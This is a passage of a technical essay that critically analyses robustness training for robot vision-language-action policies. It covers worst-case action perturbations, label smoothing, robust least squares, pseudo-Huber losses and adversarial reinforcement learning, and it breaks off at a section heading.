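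In the earlier example, the network has memorised the action 0.40 for some observation. Its residual is zero and the loss rises equally in both directions, so the search takes each component to +0.03 or −0.03 depending on where it happens to start. Over many draws, these perturbations cancel and â stays near 0.40. The last of π0's ten steps starts at τ = 0.9 and has length 0.1, and a step of that length along (â − x)/0.1 ends exactly at â. In this idealised case, the trained policy therefore still outputs 0.40, give or take about 0.004.

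When a network consistently misses the demonstration, however, the search favours the same direction in many draws. Even then, the perturbed target mostly pushes the output towards the demonstrated action.

### Perturbed labels and perturbed execution

During training, the perturbation changes the action that the policy should imitate, whereas during deployment the error is added after the policy has chosen its action. If a policy commands 0.40 and the motor adds 0.03, the arm executes 0.43, whether or not the policy was trained on perturbed actions. The error therefore affects both policies equally until the next camera image arrives, up to 0.8 seconds later.

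This training can help only if it improves the policy's commands, either on familiar observations or on the unfamiliar ones that follow an error. The action term adds none of these unfamiliar observations to the data.

The first possibility is awkward because Guo and colleagues search for δ on the assumption that a + δ is a harmful action, and then train the policy to imitate it. If the search succeeded completely, the policy would be learning to do harm. *VeCoR* (2025), a method for flow matching in general, instead trains the network towards the correct velocity and away from perturbed copies, because these are likely to lead off the data. The two treatments can't both be right about the same perturbation. The most likely explanation for Guo and colleagues' approach is that a change of 0.03 is usually harmless as an action, and that imitating it has some useful side effect on the network.

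One possible explanation is a smoother velocity field, which Guo and colleagues propose when they derive the loss. The perturbation moves *x*, so its direct effect would be on how the output changes with *x*. For the memorised action, with δ equally often positive and negative, the best field at τ = 0.9 has a slope of about −9.6, compared with −10 without perturbation. At τ = 0.99, the slope is about −18 with perturbation and −100 without. The field therefore becomes much flatter only very late in the flow, after the last point at which π0 evaluates it. Motor errors also never enter *x*, because each new chunk starts from fresh noise.

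Smoothness in the observation would be more useful. A hand that is slightly out of place gives a slightly different image, and a policy whose output changes little in response would continue to act sensibly. It should still respond somewhat to the image, because otherwise it would never correct the error. If this is how the method works, a model trained only with the action term should also cope better with mildly altered images. Guo and colleagues trained such a model, which beat π0 on images with dead pixels but did worse on rotated and shifted ones, which are closer to the images a displaced arm would produce. On that evidence, it looks doubtful that the method produces this general kind of smoothness.

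A second possible explanation for the gains is that the training makes commands steadier. On a real arm, Guo and colleagues saw the baseline policies oscillate, jitter at the gripper and drift, while their own policy moved more stably. If steadiness explains the gains, repeated draws of *z* for the same observation should give more similar chunks after the training than before. Guo and colleagues do not report this comparison, though it is easy to measure without running any episodes. They also claim, in comparing the method to label smoothing, that the training makes the policy more stochastic, which should make the chunks less similar. Their real-robot policy was also trained with the image and instruction term, so the perturbed actions may not have contributed to its steadiness.

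The third possible explanation is reduced overfitting. A network can fit the exact recorded action for each image, including the demonstrator's tremor. Labels that keep moving by 0.03 make this harder, so the network may rely more on what similar observations have in common, which would help on unfamiliar ones. If this explanation is right, the gains should be larger when demonstrations are few. On the real arm, the advantage over π0 did shrink as demonstrations increased, although this comparison again used the full method.

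The overfitting explanation also predicts that random changes should work about as well as searched ones of the same size. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (2014) gives the classic argument that random noise does little to prevent adversarial examples because it often lowers the loss instead of raising it. In the running example, a δ drawn uniformly from the permitted range raises the average loss only from 0.0025 to 0.0028, and half of all draws lower it. But this argument is about protection from an adversary, so it may not apply to Guo and colleagues' tests, where the motor errors are random or constant.

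Wang and colleagues' image experiments also don't settle whether training on worst-case noise works better than training on random noise. Their adversarial training mostly beat an earlier method that adds Gaussian noise to the input, but that method also leaves the target unchanged, so the two methods differ in more than the type of noise. For robot actions, none of Guo and colleagues' ablations includes the necessary control, a model trained on random δ with everything else equal.

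The closest comparison is the model trained without the action term, which was trained on disturbed images and instructions but not on perturbed actions. Under a constant motor bias, its gain over π0 was about two-thirds that of the model trained on perturbed actions alone, but under Gaussian motor noise it gained almost nothing. At least for constant bias, then, training can provide much of the protection without perturbing any actions.

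## Label smoothing for continuous actions

Guo and colleagues also describe training on perturbed actions as a form of label smoothing. They argue that action noise makes the learned flow less certain, so the policy overfits less to specific actions and behaves more randomly. They cite work on reinforcement learning as evidence that random behaviour supports robustness.

### Smoothing the labels of a classifier

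A classifier normally trains on labels that give the correct class a probability of 1 and every other class 0. Label smoothing moves some of that probability to the other classes. With *K* classes and a smoothing factor α, the target for class *k* changes from yₖ to

y′ₖ = (1 − α)yₖ + α/K.

With ten classes and α = 0.1, the correct class gets a target of 0.91 and each of the others gets 0.01. Cross-entropy is lowest when the predicted probabilities equal the targets, so the ideal prediction for the correct class is 0.91. With ordinary labels, the loss keeps falling as the network's score for the correct class rises further above the others. With smoothed labels, the loss is lowest when that gap is log(0.91/0.01), or about 4.5, and a larger gap increases it.

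Müller, Kornblith and Hinton (2019), in *When Does Label Smoothing Help?*, found that this changes a network's confidence much more than its accuracy. On CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes, accuracy rose from 72.1% to 72.7%, and on the larger ImageNet it stayed at 80.9%. But the average gap between the network's confidence and its accuracy on CIFAR-100 fell from 0.150 to 0.024. (Rescaling the scores of an ordinary network after training did as well, at 0.021.)

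Smoothing also discards information. Müller and colleagues found that, in the last hidden layer, images of the same class collapsed into tight clusters about equally far from every other class, so an image's position no longer reflected which other classes it resembled. This hurts a second network (the student) that learns from the outputs of the first (the teacher). On handwritten digits, a teacher trained with label smoothing made fewer errors than one trained without it (0.59% against 0.67%), but its student made more (0.91% against 0.74%).

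### Its record as a defence

Those results are all for ordinary test images. Researchers also tried label smoothing against adversarial examples, and the early reports were good. *Towards the Science of Security and Privacy in Machine Learning* (2016) records that it improved robustness to the fast gradient sign method, an attack that takes a single step along the gradient. *Adversarial Robustness via Label-Smoothing* (Goibert, 2019) reported gains against four attacks on three image datasets, with no increase in training time. *Adversarial Robustness Toolbox v1.0.0* (2018), which documents a software library, includes it as a defence because it might reduce the gradients an adversary could exploit.

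That motive is also the weakness, because a defence that only makes the gradient useless to the attacker does not remove the harmful image, and a better search may still find it. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) calls this gradient masking and identifies seven defences from a single conference that relied on it.

Fu, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *Label Smoothing and Adversarial Robustness*, checked for it on CIFAR-10 with a very strong smoothing factor of 0.9. They compared the smoothed network with one that had gone through standard adversarial training:

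| Images | Accuracy with label smoothing | Accuracy with adversarial training |
|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 94.74% | 86.83% |
| PGD, 20 steps | 74.83% | 51.24% |
| PGD with automatic step sizes | 6.86% | 49.35% |
| PGD from 20 diversified starts | 0.15% | 49.13% |
| PGD on an undefended network, then transferred | 8.15% | 85.15% |

Label smoothing appears to protect much better than adversarial training when the attack is ordinary PGD. Better searches for adversarial images remove almost all of that protection, and so do images that the attacker prepared on a different network. Fu and colleagues explain that smoothing compresses the scores into a narrow range and moves the decision boundaries, so following the gradient from the original image often leads to a point where the correct class still has the highest score. They conclude that the robustness isn't real or stable.

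Shafahi, Ghiasi and colleagues (2019), in *Label Smoothing and Logit Squeezing*, report better results, but only when label smoothing is combined with Gaussian noise on the training images. On handwritten digits, a network trained with label smoothing alone had 0% accuracy under a 40-step PGD attack. Noise alone gave about 11%, and the two together gave 77%, compared with 93% for adversarial training. They suggest that the noise extends the effect of smoothing to images slightly different from the training data.

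Adding label smoothing to adversarial training has also had mixed results. *Guidance Through Surrogate* (2022) cites a finding by Pang and colleagues that moderate smoothing improves robustness and excessive smoothing reduces it. *Uncovering the Limits of Adversarial Training against Norm-Bounded Adversarial Examples* (2020) reports that smoothing the labels of extra, machine-labelled images lowered robust accuracy.

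Gradient masking only hinders attacks that use gradients, so it can't protect a robot from a worn motor. It could still distort training, because Guo and colleagues' search for δ uses gradients. If masking stalled that search, the adversarial loss would be low even though the policy was no more robust.

### Random noise on a regression target

A policy that outputs one action and trains with a squared loss cannot represent uncertainty the way a classifier can, by spreading its output over several classes. Adding random noise to the policy's labels also does not change its best output.

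To see this, let f(o) be the policy's output for observation *o*, and let η be noise with mean zero, drawn independently of *o* and of the demonstrated action *a*. Then

E‖f(o) − (a + η)‖² = E‖f(o) − a‖² − 2E[(f(o) − a)·η] + E‖η‖².

The middle term is zero because η averages to zero whatever *f* and *a* are. The last term doesn't depend on the network. So the noise adds a constant to the loss and doesn't change which *f* minimises it.

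For example, suppose the demonstrated action is 0.40 and the label is 0.37 or 0.43 with equal probability. An output of 0.40 has an average loss of 0.0009, and an output of 0.41 has an average loss of (0.0016 + 0.0004)/2 = 0.0010. Without noise, the losses would be 0 and 0.0001, which also differ by 0.0001.

The argument that noisy labels prevent overfitting is weaker if the program draws fresh noise at every update, because the average update still moves the network's output towards the recorded action, including the demonstrator's tremor. The extra noise in individual updates may help a little, but the loss itself does not discourage memorising.

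### Random noise on the data of a flow-matching policy

In flow matching, the result depends on where the noise enters. If the noise η is added only to the target velocity, the derivation above applies. The partly noisy action *x* contains no information about η, so the average target at each *x* and the resulting policy stay the same.

Guo and colleagues change the demonstrated action itself, which shifts *x* as well. If the change were random noise η instead of the result of a search, this would be ordinary flow matching on a dataset whose actions are a + η, and the policy would generate the demonstrated actions blurred by η. Since η is independent of *a*, the variances add. If the demonstrations for some observation have a standard deviation of 0.02 and the noise has one of 0.03, the outputs have

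√(0.02² + 0.03²) ≈ 0.036.

The mean does not change. Guo and colleagues also keep the clean loss at equal weight, so random noise would blur only half of the training actions, giving an overall standard deviation of about 0.029.

Suppose a precise grasp succeeds only if the gripper's action is within 0.04 of 0.40. About 5% of actions fall outside that range when the spread is 0.02, and about 27% do when the spread is 0.036.

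The effect of smoothing on a task with two incompatible solutions depends on how far apart they are. If demonstrators pass an obstacle at −0.40 or +0.40, smoothing widens both routes but leaves the middle empty. If the routes are at −0.05 and +0.05 and any action between −0.02 and +0.02 hits the obstacle, smoothing raises the share of collisions from about 7% to 18%.

These figures assume that the policy follows the flow in very small steps. π0 takes only ten steps, and the last one ends at an average of the possible actions, which removes most of a narrow spread. For Gaussian demonstrations and a perfect flow field, ten steps reduce a spread of 0.02 to about 0.0035 and a spread of 0.036 to about 0.011. The noise still triples the policy's spread, but the policy remains more precise than the demonstrations. That precision helps the grasp, and it weakens the argument that the training makes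 behaviour much more random.

Wagenmaker, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *Posterior Behavioral Cloning*, add noise to demonstrated actions so that the policy tries varied actions and later reinforcement learning can discover which of them work. They prove that, in some tasks, adding the same noise in every state prevents a policy from having both good initial performance and enough variety, because the noise hurts performance in states where the data already make the right action clear.

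Their method therefore adds more noise where the demonstrator's behaviour is uncertain. In a simple Gaussian case with a prior variance of 1, the extra variance after *k* demonstrations of the same situation is s²/(s² + k), where *s* is the standard deviation of the demonstrator's own actions. With s = 0.02, the total standard deviation is about 0.028 after one demonstration and 0.0202 after fifty. In practice, they train several networks on resampled data and set the noise by how much the networks disagree.

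On a simulated lifting task, with a learned value function choosing among sampled actions, the success rate after 1,000 trial runs was 59.4% for ordinary behaviour cloning, 61.5% with constant noise and 74.2% with uncertainty-based noise. On another task, constant noise did slightly better than uncertainty-based noise (77.9% against 75.0%). Both results depend on a reward to distinguish good actions from bad, which Guo and colleagues' method lacks.

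### Worst-case noise pushes actions apart

Random noise only adds a constant to a squared loss because it is unrelated to the residual, whereas the search chooses δ based on the residual. In the running example, the residual is −0.05. If δ were +0.03 or −0.03 at random, the average loss with a flat field would be 0.0034, which is the clean loss of 0.0025 plus 0.0009. The worst δ gives 0.0064. The extra 0.0030 comes from the cross term, which depends on the network's output when δ is chosen this way, so the best output can change.

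The direction of the change is also systematic. With â again as the average of the actions that could have led to *x*, the residual of the best velocity field is

r = (â − a)/(1 − τ).

The worst δ has the opposite sign to the residual, so it moves *a* away from â. When the demonstrations have a spread of 0.02 around 0.40, â stays close to 0.40 for most of the flow. A search that always finds the worst δ then turns 0.42 into 0.45 and 0.38 into 0.35. The perturbed actions have a spread of about 0.048, compared with 0.036 under random noise with a standard deviation of 0.03.

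With the two routes at −0.05 and +0.05, the search mostly pushes each route away from the obstacle, whereas random noise would spread both routes into it. The search behaves like random noise only when the network has exactly fitted a single action. Label smoothing is therefore an analogy, and the results for random noise don't apply to the method.

### Tokens are the closest case

For OpenVLA's action tokens, Guo and colleagues' loss is almost literally label smoothing, since it moves half of the probability from the demonstrated bin to its two neighbours. Searching for the worst bin smooths more strongly than picking at random among the demonstrated bin and its neighbours, which would move only a third of the probability to the neighbours.

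Standard label smoothing with α = 0.5 would also leave about half of the probability on the demonstrated bin, but it would give each of the other bins 0.002, however far it is from the demonstrated one. Moving probability only to the neighbouring bins makes much more sense for a motor command, because an error of one bin is tiny. If the policy always executes its most probable token, neither kind of smoothing makes its behaviour more random.

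### Does more random behaviour help?

Guo and colleagues base this claim on Eysenbach and Levine (2021), *Maximum Entropy RL (Provably) Solves Some Robust RL Problems*. In maximum-entropy reinforcement learning, a policy maximises its expected reward plus a bonus for entropy, a measure of how spread out its actions are. Eysenbach and Levine prove that this also maximises a lower bound on the reward under the worst dynamics in a certain set. The dynamics determine how the world responds to each action. The theorem covers a larger set when the policy is more random. It is relevant to miscalibrated motors because miscalibration changes the dynamics.

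The result assumes that the reward is positive at every step and that the next state has finite entropy given the current state and action. A reward that stays at zero until the task is complete violates the first assumption, and a deterministic simulator with continuous states violates the second. Adding a small constant to the reward and a little noise to the simulator could probably fix both problems. The policy must also train on a pessimistic version of the reward, which combines the reward's logarithm with the entropy of the next state.

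Imitation learning's lack of a reward is harder to fix. A maximum-entropy policy loses reward when its random actions fail, so it learns to act randomly where many actions work and precisely where few do. It also trains on the consequences of its random actions and can learn to recover from them. By contrast, noise added to demonstrated actions has the same radius in open space as during grasping, and the training data don't show what the changed actions would have caused.

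Eysenbach and Levine show this difference in a navigation task. Their policy moves with little randomness past heavily penalised regions and with more randomness afterwards, so it often gets around an obstacle that they added after training. Ordinary reinforcement learning with independent Gaussian noise on its actions could also get around the obstacle, but not without entering the penalised regions.

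An ordinary policy and a maximum-entropy policy were trained to insert a peg, then tested against the worst displacement of the hole that a search could find. Both succeeded almost every time when the displacement was small. At 1.5 and 2 cm only the maximum-entropy policy still worked, and beyond 2 cm neither did. In a pushing task where the object was moved partway through an episode, only the policy trained with the largest entropy bonus withstood the larger disturbances.

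Randomness without a reward can help too, but only in a narrow case. Take the grasp again, with a tolerance of 0.04 around 0.40, and add a constant motor bias. The table gives the share of executed actions within the tolerance:

| Motor bias | Spread of commands 0.02 | Spread of commands 0.036 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 95% | 73% |
| 0.03 | 69% | 58% |
| 0.06 | 16% | 29% |

The wider policy does better only when the bias is large enough to make the typical command miss. It does worse with no bias or with the bias of 0.03 that Guo and colleagues tested.

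The results of Guo and colleagues also give some reason to doubt that training on perturbed actions made the policy's commands much more random. The uniform noise in their tests was small, yet it cut π0's success rate by about a third. Similar randomness in the trained policy's commands should therefore have lowered its success rate in undisturbed episodes. But the model they trained on perturbed actions alone completed 96.0% of those episodes, the same as π0.

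## Outlier penalties and the weight given to badly fitted actions

Guo and colleagues describe their method in a third way, as a penalty on outliers. The worst-case δ widens any existing gap between the network's velocity and the target. They write that the squared loss therefore amplifies any mismatch "quadratically", so training penalises actions the policy cannot fit well and improves performance in corner cases.

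The claim about the direction of δ is correct, at least in a flat field. But training concentrates on outliers only if δ raises their share of the loss, and a larger gap doesn't guarantee a larger share.

An outlier in robot data may be a rare but correct action, such as when a demonstrator misses a handle, backs off and tries again. Few other recordings show how to recover from a miss, so the policy should learn from this one. An outlier may also be a fault, such as a careless knock or a command recorded against the wrong image, which the policy should ignore. Both can produce the same large residual, and a loss that depends only on the residual then gives them the same weight.

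### The worst-case loss for a fixed input

Suppose again that the velocity field is flat. For one component with residual *r*, the worst-case loss is

max over |δ| ≤ ε of (r − δ)² = (|r| + ε)² = r² + 2ε|r| + ε².

The last term is constant and doesn't affect training, so the search effectively adds an absolute-error term, 2ε|r|, to the squared error.

With ε = 0.03, worst-case noise multiplies the loss on a residual of 0.01 by 16, from 0.0001 to 0.0016, and the loss on a residual of 0.5 by 1.12, from 0.25 to 0.281. The outlier's loss rises more in absolute terms (0.031 against 0.0015), but its share of the total falls. In a batch with a hundred residuals of 0.01 and one of 0.5, the outlier accounts for 96% of the ordinary loss and 64% of the worst-case loss. With Guo and colleagues' three-step search, the loss would be multiplied on average by about 11 for the small residual and 1.09 for the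 outlier.

The extra penalty grows linearly with the mismatch, not quadratically. The gradient of its absolute-error term therefore pushes every component towards its target with the same strength, 2ε, however large the residual.

Adversarial training can make a policy follow outliers less. Suppose a policy outputs a single action, and ten demonstrations of the same situation contain the action 0.40 nine times and 0.90 once. Squared error is lowest at the mean, 0.45, and absolute error is lowest at the median, 0.40. The sum of the clean and worst-case losses is lowest at 0.438, so the perturbation moves the policy away from the outlier. This helps if 0.90 was a mistake but hurts if it was a recovery.

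### Robust least squares

The calculation is much older than flow matching. In *Robust Solutions to Least-Squares Problems with Uncertain Data*, El Ghaoui and Lebret (1997) studied linear models whose inputs and labels may both be wrong by a bounded amount, and minimised the largest error that could result. They interpret the method as a form of Tikhonov regularisation, which penalises large coefficients.

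Chen and Kelley (2024), in *Robust Solutions of Nonlinear Least Squares Problems via Min-max Optimization*, derive the formula above for nonlinear models with noise only on the labels, with the same limit on every component. In one of their examples, the model has as many coefficients as labels and can fit all of them exactly, so the robust solution is identical to the ordinary one, with a worst-case loss of ε² per label. Worst-case label noise therefore changes the solution only where the model has to compromise between labels.

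For a linear model, noise on the inputs instead adds a penalty on the size of the coefficients. The textbook chapter *Robust approximation* shows that the worst-case error is the ordinary error plus a multiple of that size, because larger coefficients magnify input errors. If the noise on each input feature has its own bound, the penalty falls on the absolute values of the coefficients, as *A First Course in Sparse Optimization* (2026) explains. This penalty gives the Lasso, a method known for setting many coefficients to exactly zero. *Theory and Applications of Robust Optimization* (2010) reports a proof by Xu, Caramanis and Mannor that this sparsity follows from the robustness.

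An absolute-value penalty on residuals similarly favours a fit with many residuals at or near zero and a few large ones, which is undesirable in a penalty on outliers.

Robust fits are also less accurate when nothing is perturbed. In an example with uncertain inputs from *Robust approximation*, the error of ordinary least squares ranged from about 0.52 to 4.9 depending on the perturbation, while the robust fit's error stayed between 2.0 and 2.6. *Robust Least Squares Methods Under Bounded Data Uncertainties* (2013) likewise found that ordinary least squares usually has the smaller error when the perturbations are small.

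### When the input moves too

Guo and colleagues' δ shifts the label and the input together. With *J* again as the slope of the field, the worst-case loss for one component becomes approximately

(|r| + mε)², where m = |1 − τJ|.

The term m²ε² is no longer constant, so training can lower the loss by changing the slope of the field without fitting any demonstration better. This corresponds to the penalty on coefficients.

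The slope also changes which actions receive the largest penalty. For an action that the network has almost memorised, *m* is about 10 at τ = 0.9. The loss for a residual of 0.01 then rises from 0.0001 to 0.096, which is three times the increase for a residual of 0.5 in a flat field. The well-fitted action therefore receives the larger penalty even in absolute terms.

The moving input can make the method penalise outliers in one case, where the network has memorised an isolated action but learned a spread for the common ones. If that spread is 0.1, *m* at τ = 0.9 is 10 for the isolated action and 5.5 for the others. The isolated action then receives the larger penalty because the network fits it too closely, which is the reverse of Guo and colleagues' explanation.

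When an action has many components, changing one can alter the residuals of the others, so the signs of the residuals no longer determine the worst corner of the box. Chen and Kelley point out that maximising a convex quadratic function over a box is NP-hard in general, so no known method solves every large case efficiently. The formula therefore describes the method's behaviour only approximately.

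### Residuals that training cannot remove

In ordinary regression, a large residual suggests that the label is unusual. It is weaker evidence in flow matching, because even a perfect field has residuals. If the demonstrated actions for an observation are Gaussian with a standard deviation of 0.1, these residuals have a standard deviation of 0.10 at τ = 0, 0.20 at τ = 0.5 and 0.74 at τ = 0.9. An ordinary action late in the flow can easily have a larger residual than a very unusual action at the start.

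Suppose that, for one observation, 99% of demonstrations contain the action 0.40 and 1% contain a correct alternative, 0.90. For a draw with z = 0, the magnitude of the perfect field's residual on the rare action is about 0.5 at τ = 0, grows to 2.3 at τ = 0.8, and drops to 0.02 at τ = 0.9, where the action can be identified from *x*. During the first 80% of the flow, the two actions cannot yet be distinguished from *x*, so the large residual does not mean the network has failed to learn the rare action. Extra pressure to fit this example would only distort the average.

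The absolute-error term distorts the learned field. Suppose the point x = 0.10 at τ = 0.5 came from the action 0.40 with probability 0.9 and from 0.20 with probability 0.1. The targets are 0.60 and 0.20, and flow matching requires their weighted average, 0.56. With the input held fixed, the sum of the clean and worst-case losses is lowest at 0.572. The field is therefore biased towards the more common action, and the proof that it carries noise to the distribution of demonstrations no longer applies.

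The shift in the input may limit the damage. As long as *x* is compatible with both actions, the search tends to move 0.40 to 0.43 and 0.20 to 0.17. Ordinary flow matching on these shifted actions would still produce the rare action 10% of the time, though slightly displaced, so the distortion need not make rare actions rarer.

### Limiting the influence of outliers

Robust statistics usually takes the opposite approach and reduces the influence of outliers. The Huber loss, from 1964, is quadratic for small residuals and linear for large ones. The pseudo-Huber loss is a smooth version,

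H(r) = c²(√(1 + r²/c²) − 1),

where *c* sets the size at which a residual starts to count as large. Far below *c*, the loss is about r²/2, and far above it, about c|r|.

For a fixed input, the table compares the derivative of each loss with respect to the residual, which measures how strongly the loss pushes the output towards its target. The pseudo-Huber loss uses c = 0.1 and is doubled to match squared error for small residuals.

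| Loss | Push at residual 0.01 | Push at residual 0.5 | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Squared error | 0.02 | 1.00 | 50 |
| Squared error plus worst-case loss, ε = 0.03 | 0.10 | 2.06 | 21 |
| Pseudo-Huber, c = 0.1 | 0.02 | 0.20 | 10 |

Both alternatives reduce the outlier's relative influence. Worst-case training increases the gradient from well-fitted actions, while the pseudo-Huber loss caps the gradient from badly fitted ones. The cap reduces the influence of gross errors much more. At a residual of 5, the pseudo-Huber gradient is still 0.20, while the combined loss has a gradient of about 20.

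Khrapov, Popov and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Diffusion Models's Data-Corruption Resistance using Scheduled Pseudo-Huber Loss*, tested this loss on diffusion models. They fine-tuned an image generator on seven small sets of pictures, with up to 45% of each set replaced by unrelated images, and measured how much the corruption reduced the output's similarity to the clean pictures. Their schedule makes *c* small in the early generation steps, when the sample is mostly noise, because they consider these steps the most vulnerable to outliers. It raises *c* towards the end, when the model restores fine detail.

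At 45% corruption, the scheduled loss did better than squared error on five of the seven sets. On the other two, similarity fell by 0.13 and 0.22 with the scheduled loss but by only 0.01 and 0.00 with squared error. Averaged over all seven, similarity fell by 0.20 with squared error, 0.21 with a fixed *c* and 0.10 with the schedule, so the benefit came from the schedule. A second experiment adapted a speech generator to a new voice using 16 recordings of the right speaker and 4 of someone else. Average similarity to the right voice was high with either loss, but the scheduled loss produced fewer very poor samples.

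These results are for images and speech, with outliers from an entirely different source, whereas a bad robot demonstration usually resembles a good one much more closely. The pseudo-Huber loss also doesn't generally have its minimum at the average target. Khrapov and colleagues note that squared error is essential to the proof that fitting individual noisy examples is equivalent to fitting the averaged field. In the example with targets 0.60 and 0.20, the pseudo-Huber loss with c = 0.1 is lowest at about 0.589, which is further from the average of 0.56 than the minimum of the combined worst-case loss is. No shift in the data compensates for this here, so the policy would tend to produce the rare action less often.

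The objection doesn't apply to policies that output an action directly, because they have no velocity field to distort. *Fine-Tuning Vision-Language-Action Models*, for example, trains its continuous-action variant of OpenVLA with absolute error, which is minimized by predicting the median of the demonstrated actions.

Filtering outliers similarly risks discarding good data. Dao, Ta and colleagues (2023) prove in *A High-Quality Robust Diffusion Framework for Corrupted Dataset* that adding noise brings the distributions of clean data and outliers closer together. They warn that a filter strong enough to separate the two at high noise levels could remove rare but legitimate data and still miss the outliers. Their method therefore filters on the model's estimate of the noise-free image. The equivalent for a robot policy would be to compare final actions instead of partly noisy ones.

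### Choosing a loss for robot demonstrations

If people have checked the demonstrations and the unusual ones are recoveries, it is better to use squared error and sample the recoveries more often. The extra sampling raises their influence directly, and the field remains a proper average for the reweighted data. Recoveries also tend to have distinct camera images, since the gripper is visibly in the wrong place, so the policy can learn them without compromising on the usual action.

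A pseudo-Huber loss makes more sense for a large, unchecked dataset that probably contains gross errors. Training against worst-case label noise, as in Chen and Kelley's setting, suits data in which every label may be off by a small, bounded amount. None of these losses can distinguish recoveries from faults when a dataset contains both, so the person training the policy needs other information, such as whether the episode succeeded after the unusual action.

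An outlier penalty has little scope to help with the datasets in Guo and colleagues' experiments. In explaining why π0 failed under action noise on the real arm, they write that the fine-tuning data seldom contain recoveries, and penalizing badly fitted actions more heavily cannot teach the policy recoveries that are not in the data.

They also do not test the claim directly. They report a fall in average adversarial loss, which could come entirely from actions the policy already fitted well. A direct test would rank the demonstrated actions by their loss under π0, averaged over many draws of *z* at the same flow times, and check whether the worst-fitted 1% improved more after training on worst-case noise than after the same amount of ordinary training.

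## Training on the consequences of action noise

After a motor error the arm is slightly out of place, and the policy's next commands either bring it back or let the error stand. In a one-dimensional model, let *e* be the distance between the hand and its proper position, *w* the motor error at each step, and *k* the fraction of the displacement that the policy corrects per step. Then

e ← (1 − k)e + w.

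If *w* is a constant bias of 0.03, *e* settles at 0.03/k, which is 0.30 for a policy that corrects a tenth of the displacement at each step and 0.06 for one that corrects half. If *w* is random with a standard deviation of 0.03, the standard deviation of *e* settles at 0.069 and 0.035 respectively. With k = 0, the error keeps growing for the whole episode.

Perturbing the labels in a fixed dataset adds no examples of a displaced hand, so it can change *k* only by accident. A policy can learn to correct for displacement by practising under disturbance with a reward for finishing the task, or by imitating a demonstrator who corrects for disturbances.

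### An adversary inside the training episodes

In reinforcement learning, the policy acts in a simulator or on a robot, and training makes the actions that lead to more reward more likely. Tessler, Efroni and Mannor (2019), in *Action Robust Reinforcement Learning and Applications in Continuous Control*, add an adversary to these episodes in one of two ways. Let *a* be the policy's action, ā the adversary's, and α a number between 0 and 1. In the replacement setting, the robot executes ā instead of *a* with probability α. In the mixing setting, it always executes

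(1 − α)a + αā.

They compare replacement to someone suddenly pushing the robot, and mixing to a constant force, such as the pull of extra weight. With α = 0.1 and commands between −1 and 1, mixing can change a command of 0.40 to any value from 0.26 to 0.46. The largest error, 0.14, is nearly five times Guo and colleagues' radius.

The adversary trains on the outcome of episodes. A third network, the critic, estimates the total future reward after an action. Training moves the policy's actions towards higher estimates and the adversary's towards lower ones. The adversary can therefore learn that a small push matters near a handle but not in open space, which it couldn't learn from the flow-matching loss.

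Tessler and colleagues prove that under replacement some deterministic policy is always optimal, whereas under mixing the best policy may have to be random. Suppose, for example, that under mixing the arm fails if its command lands on any of a row of narrow obstacles 0.2 apart, and the adversary can shift the command by up to 0.1. The adversary can then push any fixed command onto an obstacle. But if there is an obstacle at 0.10 and the policy picks 0.05 or 0.15 at random, the adversary has to choose its shift without knowing which command was picked, so it succeeds only half the time. This justifies random behaviour only against an adversary that adapts to the policy, and a worn motor does not adapt.

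The experiments used MuJoCo, a physics simulator. Tessler and colleagues tuned their settings on Hopper, a one-legged robot, and used the same settings for other tasks. They tested the policies on robots with masses that had not occurred in training, and with random actions replacing some of the policy's own. In most tasks, both kinds of adversarial training beat ordinary training, even without any disturbance. The exception they discuss is balancing a pole on a cart, where the replacement version did worse than ordinary training, perhaps because the adversary was too strong for the policy to learn the task. Small changes to the mixing version's settings could also change its performance radically.

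Tessler and colleagues suggest that an adversary improves undisturbed performance by acting as a regulariser. Exploration probably matters too, since on Hopper the replacement version beat the baseline even with no other source of exploratory actions. A policy that only imitates demonstrations would gain nothing from this exploration.

In another experiment, episodes were collected without the adversary, but the policy was still trained to withstand it. This preserved most of the benefit in the mixing setting, but in the replacement setting the benefit required the adversary to act during the episodes. So a critic may be able to learn the effects of small errors from ordinary exploration, while large errors have to occur during training.

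In *Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning*, Pinto, Davidson and colleagues (2017) trained an adversary that applies forces to the robot's body instead of changing its commands. They treat any difference between the simulator and reality as an extra force, so a policy that withstands the adversary should also tolerate an inaccurate simulator. However, *Taming the Adversary* (2026) notes that the adversary can learn faster than the policy, which makes the disturbances too aggressive and training unstable.

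*Robust Reinforcement Learning through Efficient Adversarial Herding* (2023) trains policies against a group of adversaries. It then freezes each finished policy and trains a new adversary against it, with ten random seeds, a test that is missing from the VLA work. Policies trained with Pinto and colleagues' single adversary were fairly robust to random action noise, but the group-trained policies were more robust to the new adversary. Success under random noise is therefore weak evidence of worst-case robustness.

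### Fine-tuning a VLA under noise

*RobustVLA* (Hongyin Zhang, Shuo Zhang and colleagues, 2025) applies reinforcement learning to VLAs. It is separate from Guo and colleagues' method of the same name. Training starts from OpenVLA-OFT, the continuous-action variant of OpenVLA, with additional weights from RIPT-VLA, an earlier reinforcement learning method. The policy then attempts LIBERO tasks in simulation with noise added to its images and commands.

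The policy makes several attempts from the same starting situation, and each attempt's advantage is its reward minus the average reward of the others. If one of four attempts succeeds, its advantage is 1 and each failure's is −⅓. Training makes the actions of the successful attempt more likely and those of the failures less likely. If all four succeed or all four fail, rewarding success alone would give every attempt an advantage of zero, so the reward also includes ten smaller terms, such as those for matching sub-goal images and moving smoothly.

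Two bounds on how much reward the policy loses relative to an expert motivate the rest of the method. With noisy observations,

loss ≤ C · (q + λν),

where *q* is the starting policy's distance from the expert, λ is the policy's sensitivity (how fast its action changes with the observation) and ν is the largest observation error. With Gaussian action noise of standard deviation σ in *d* dimensions,

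loss ≤ C · (q + Δ₁ + … + Δ_N + σ√d),

where Δᵢ is the largest change that update *i* makes to the policy's action in any state. The factor *C* is of order H · L_r · (L_f)^H for an episode of *H* steps, where L_r and L_f limit how fast the reward and the next state can change with the current state and action.

Each bound leads to a penalty. To reduce λ, training penalises the squared gradient of the action's log-probability with respect to the observation, up to a cap. To reduce the Δᵢ, it penalises the squared distance between the average actions of the new and the previous policy in the same state. Hongyin Zhang and colleagues call the second a smoothness penalty and present it as the defence against action noise.

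### Limiting the size of an update

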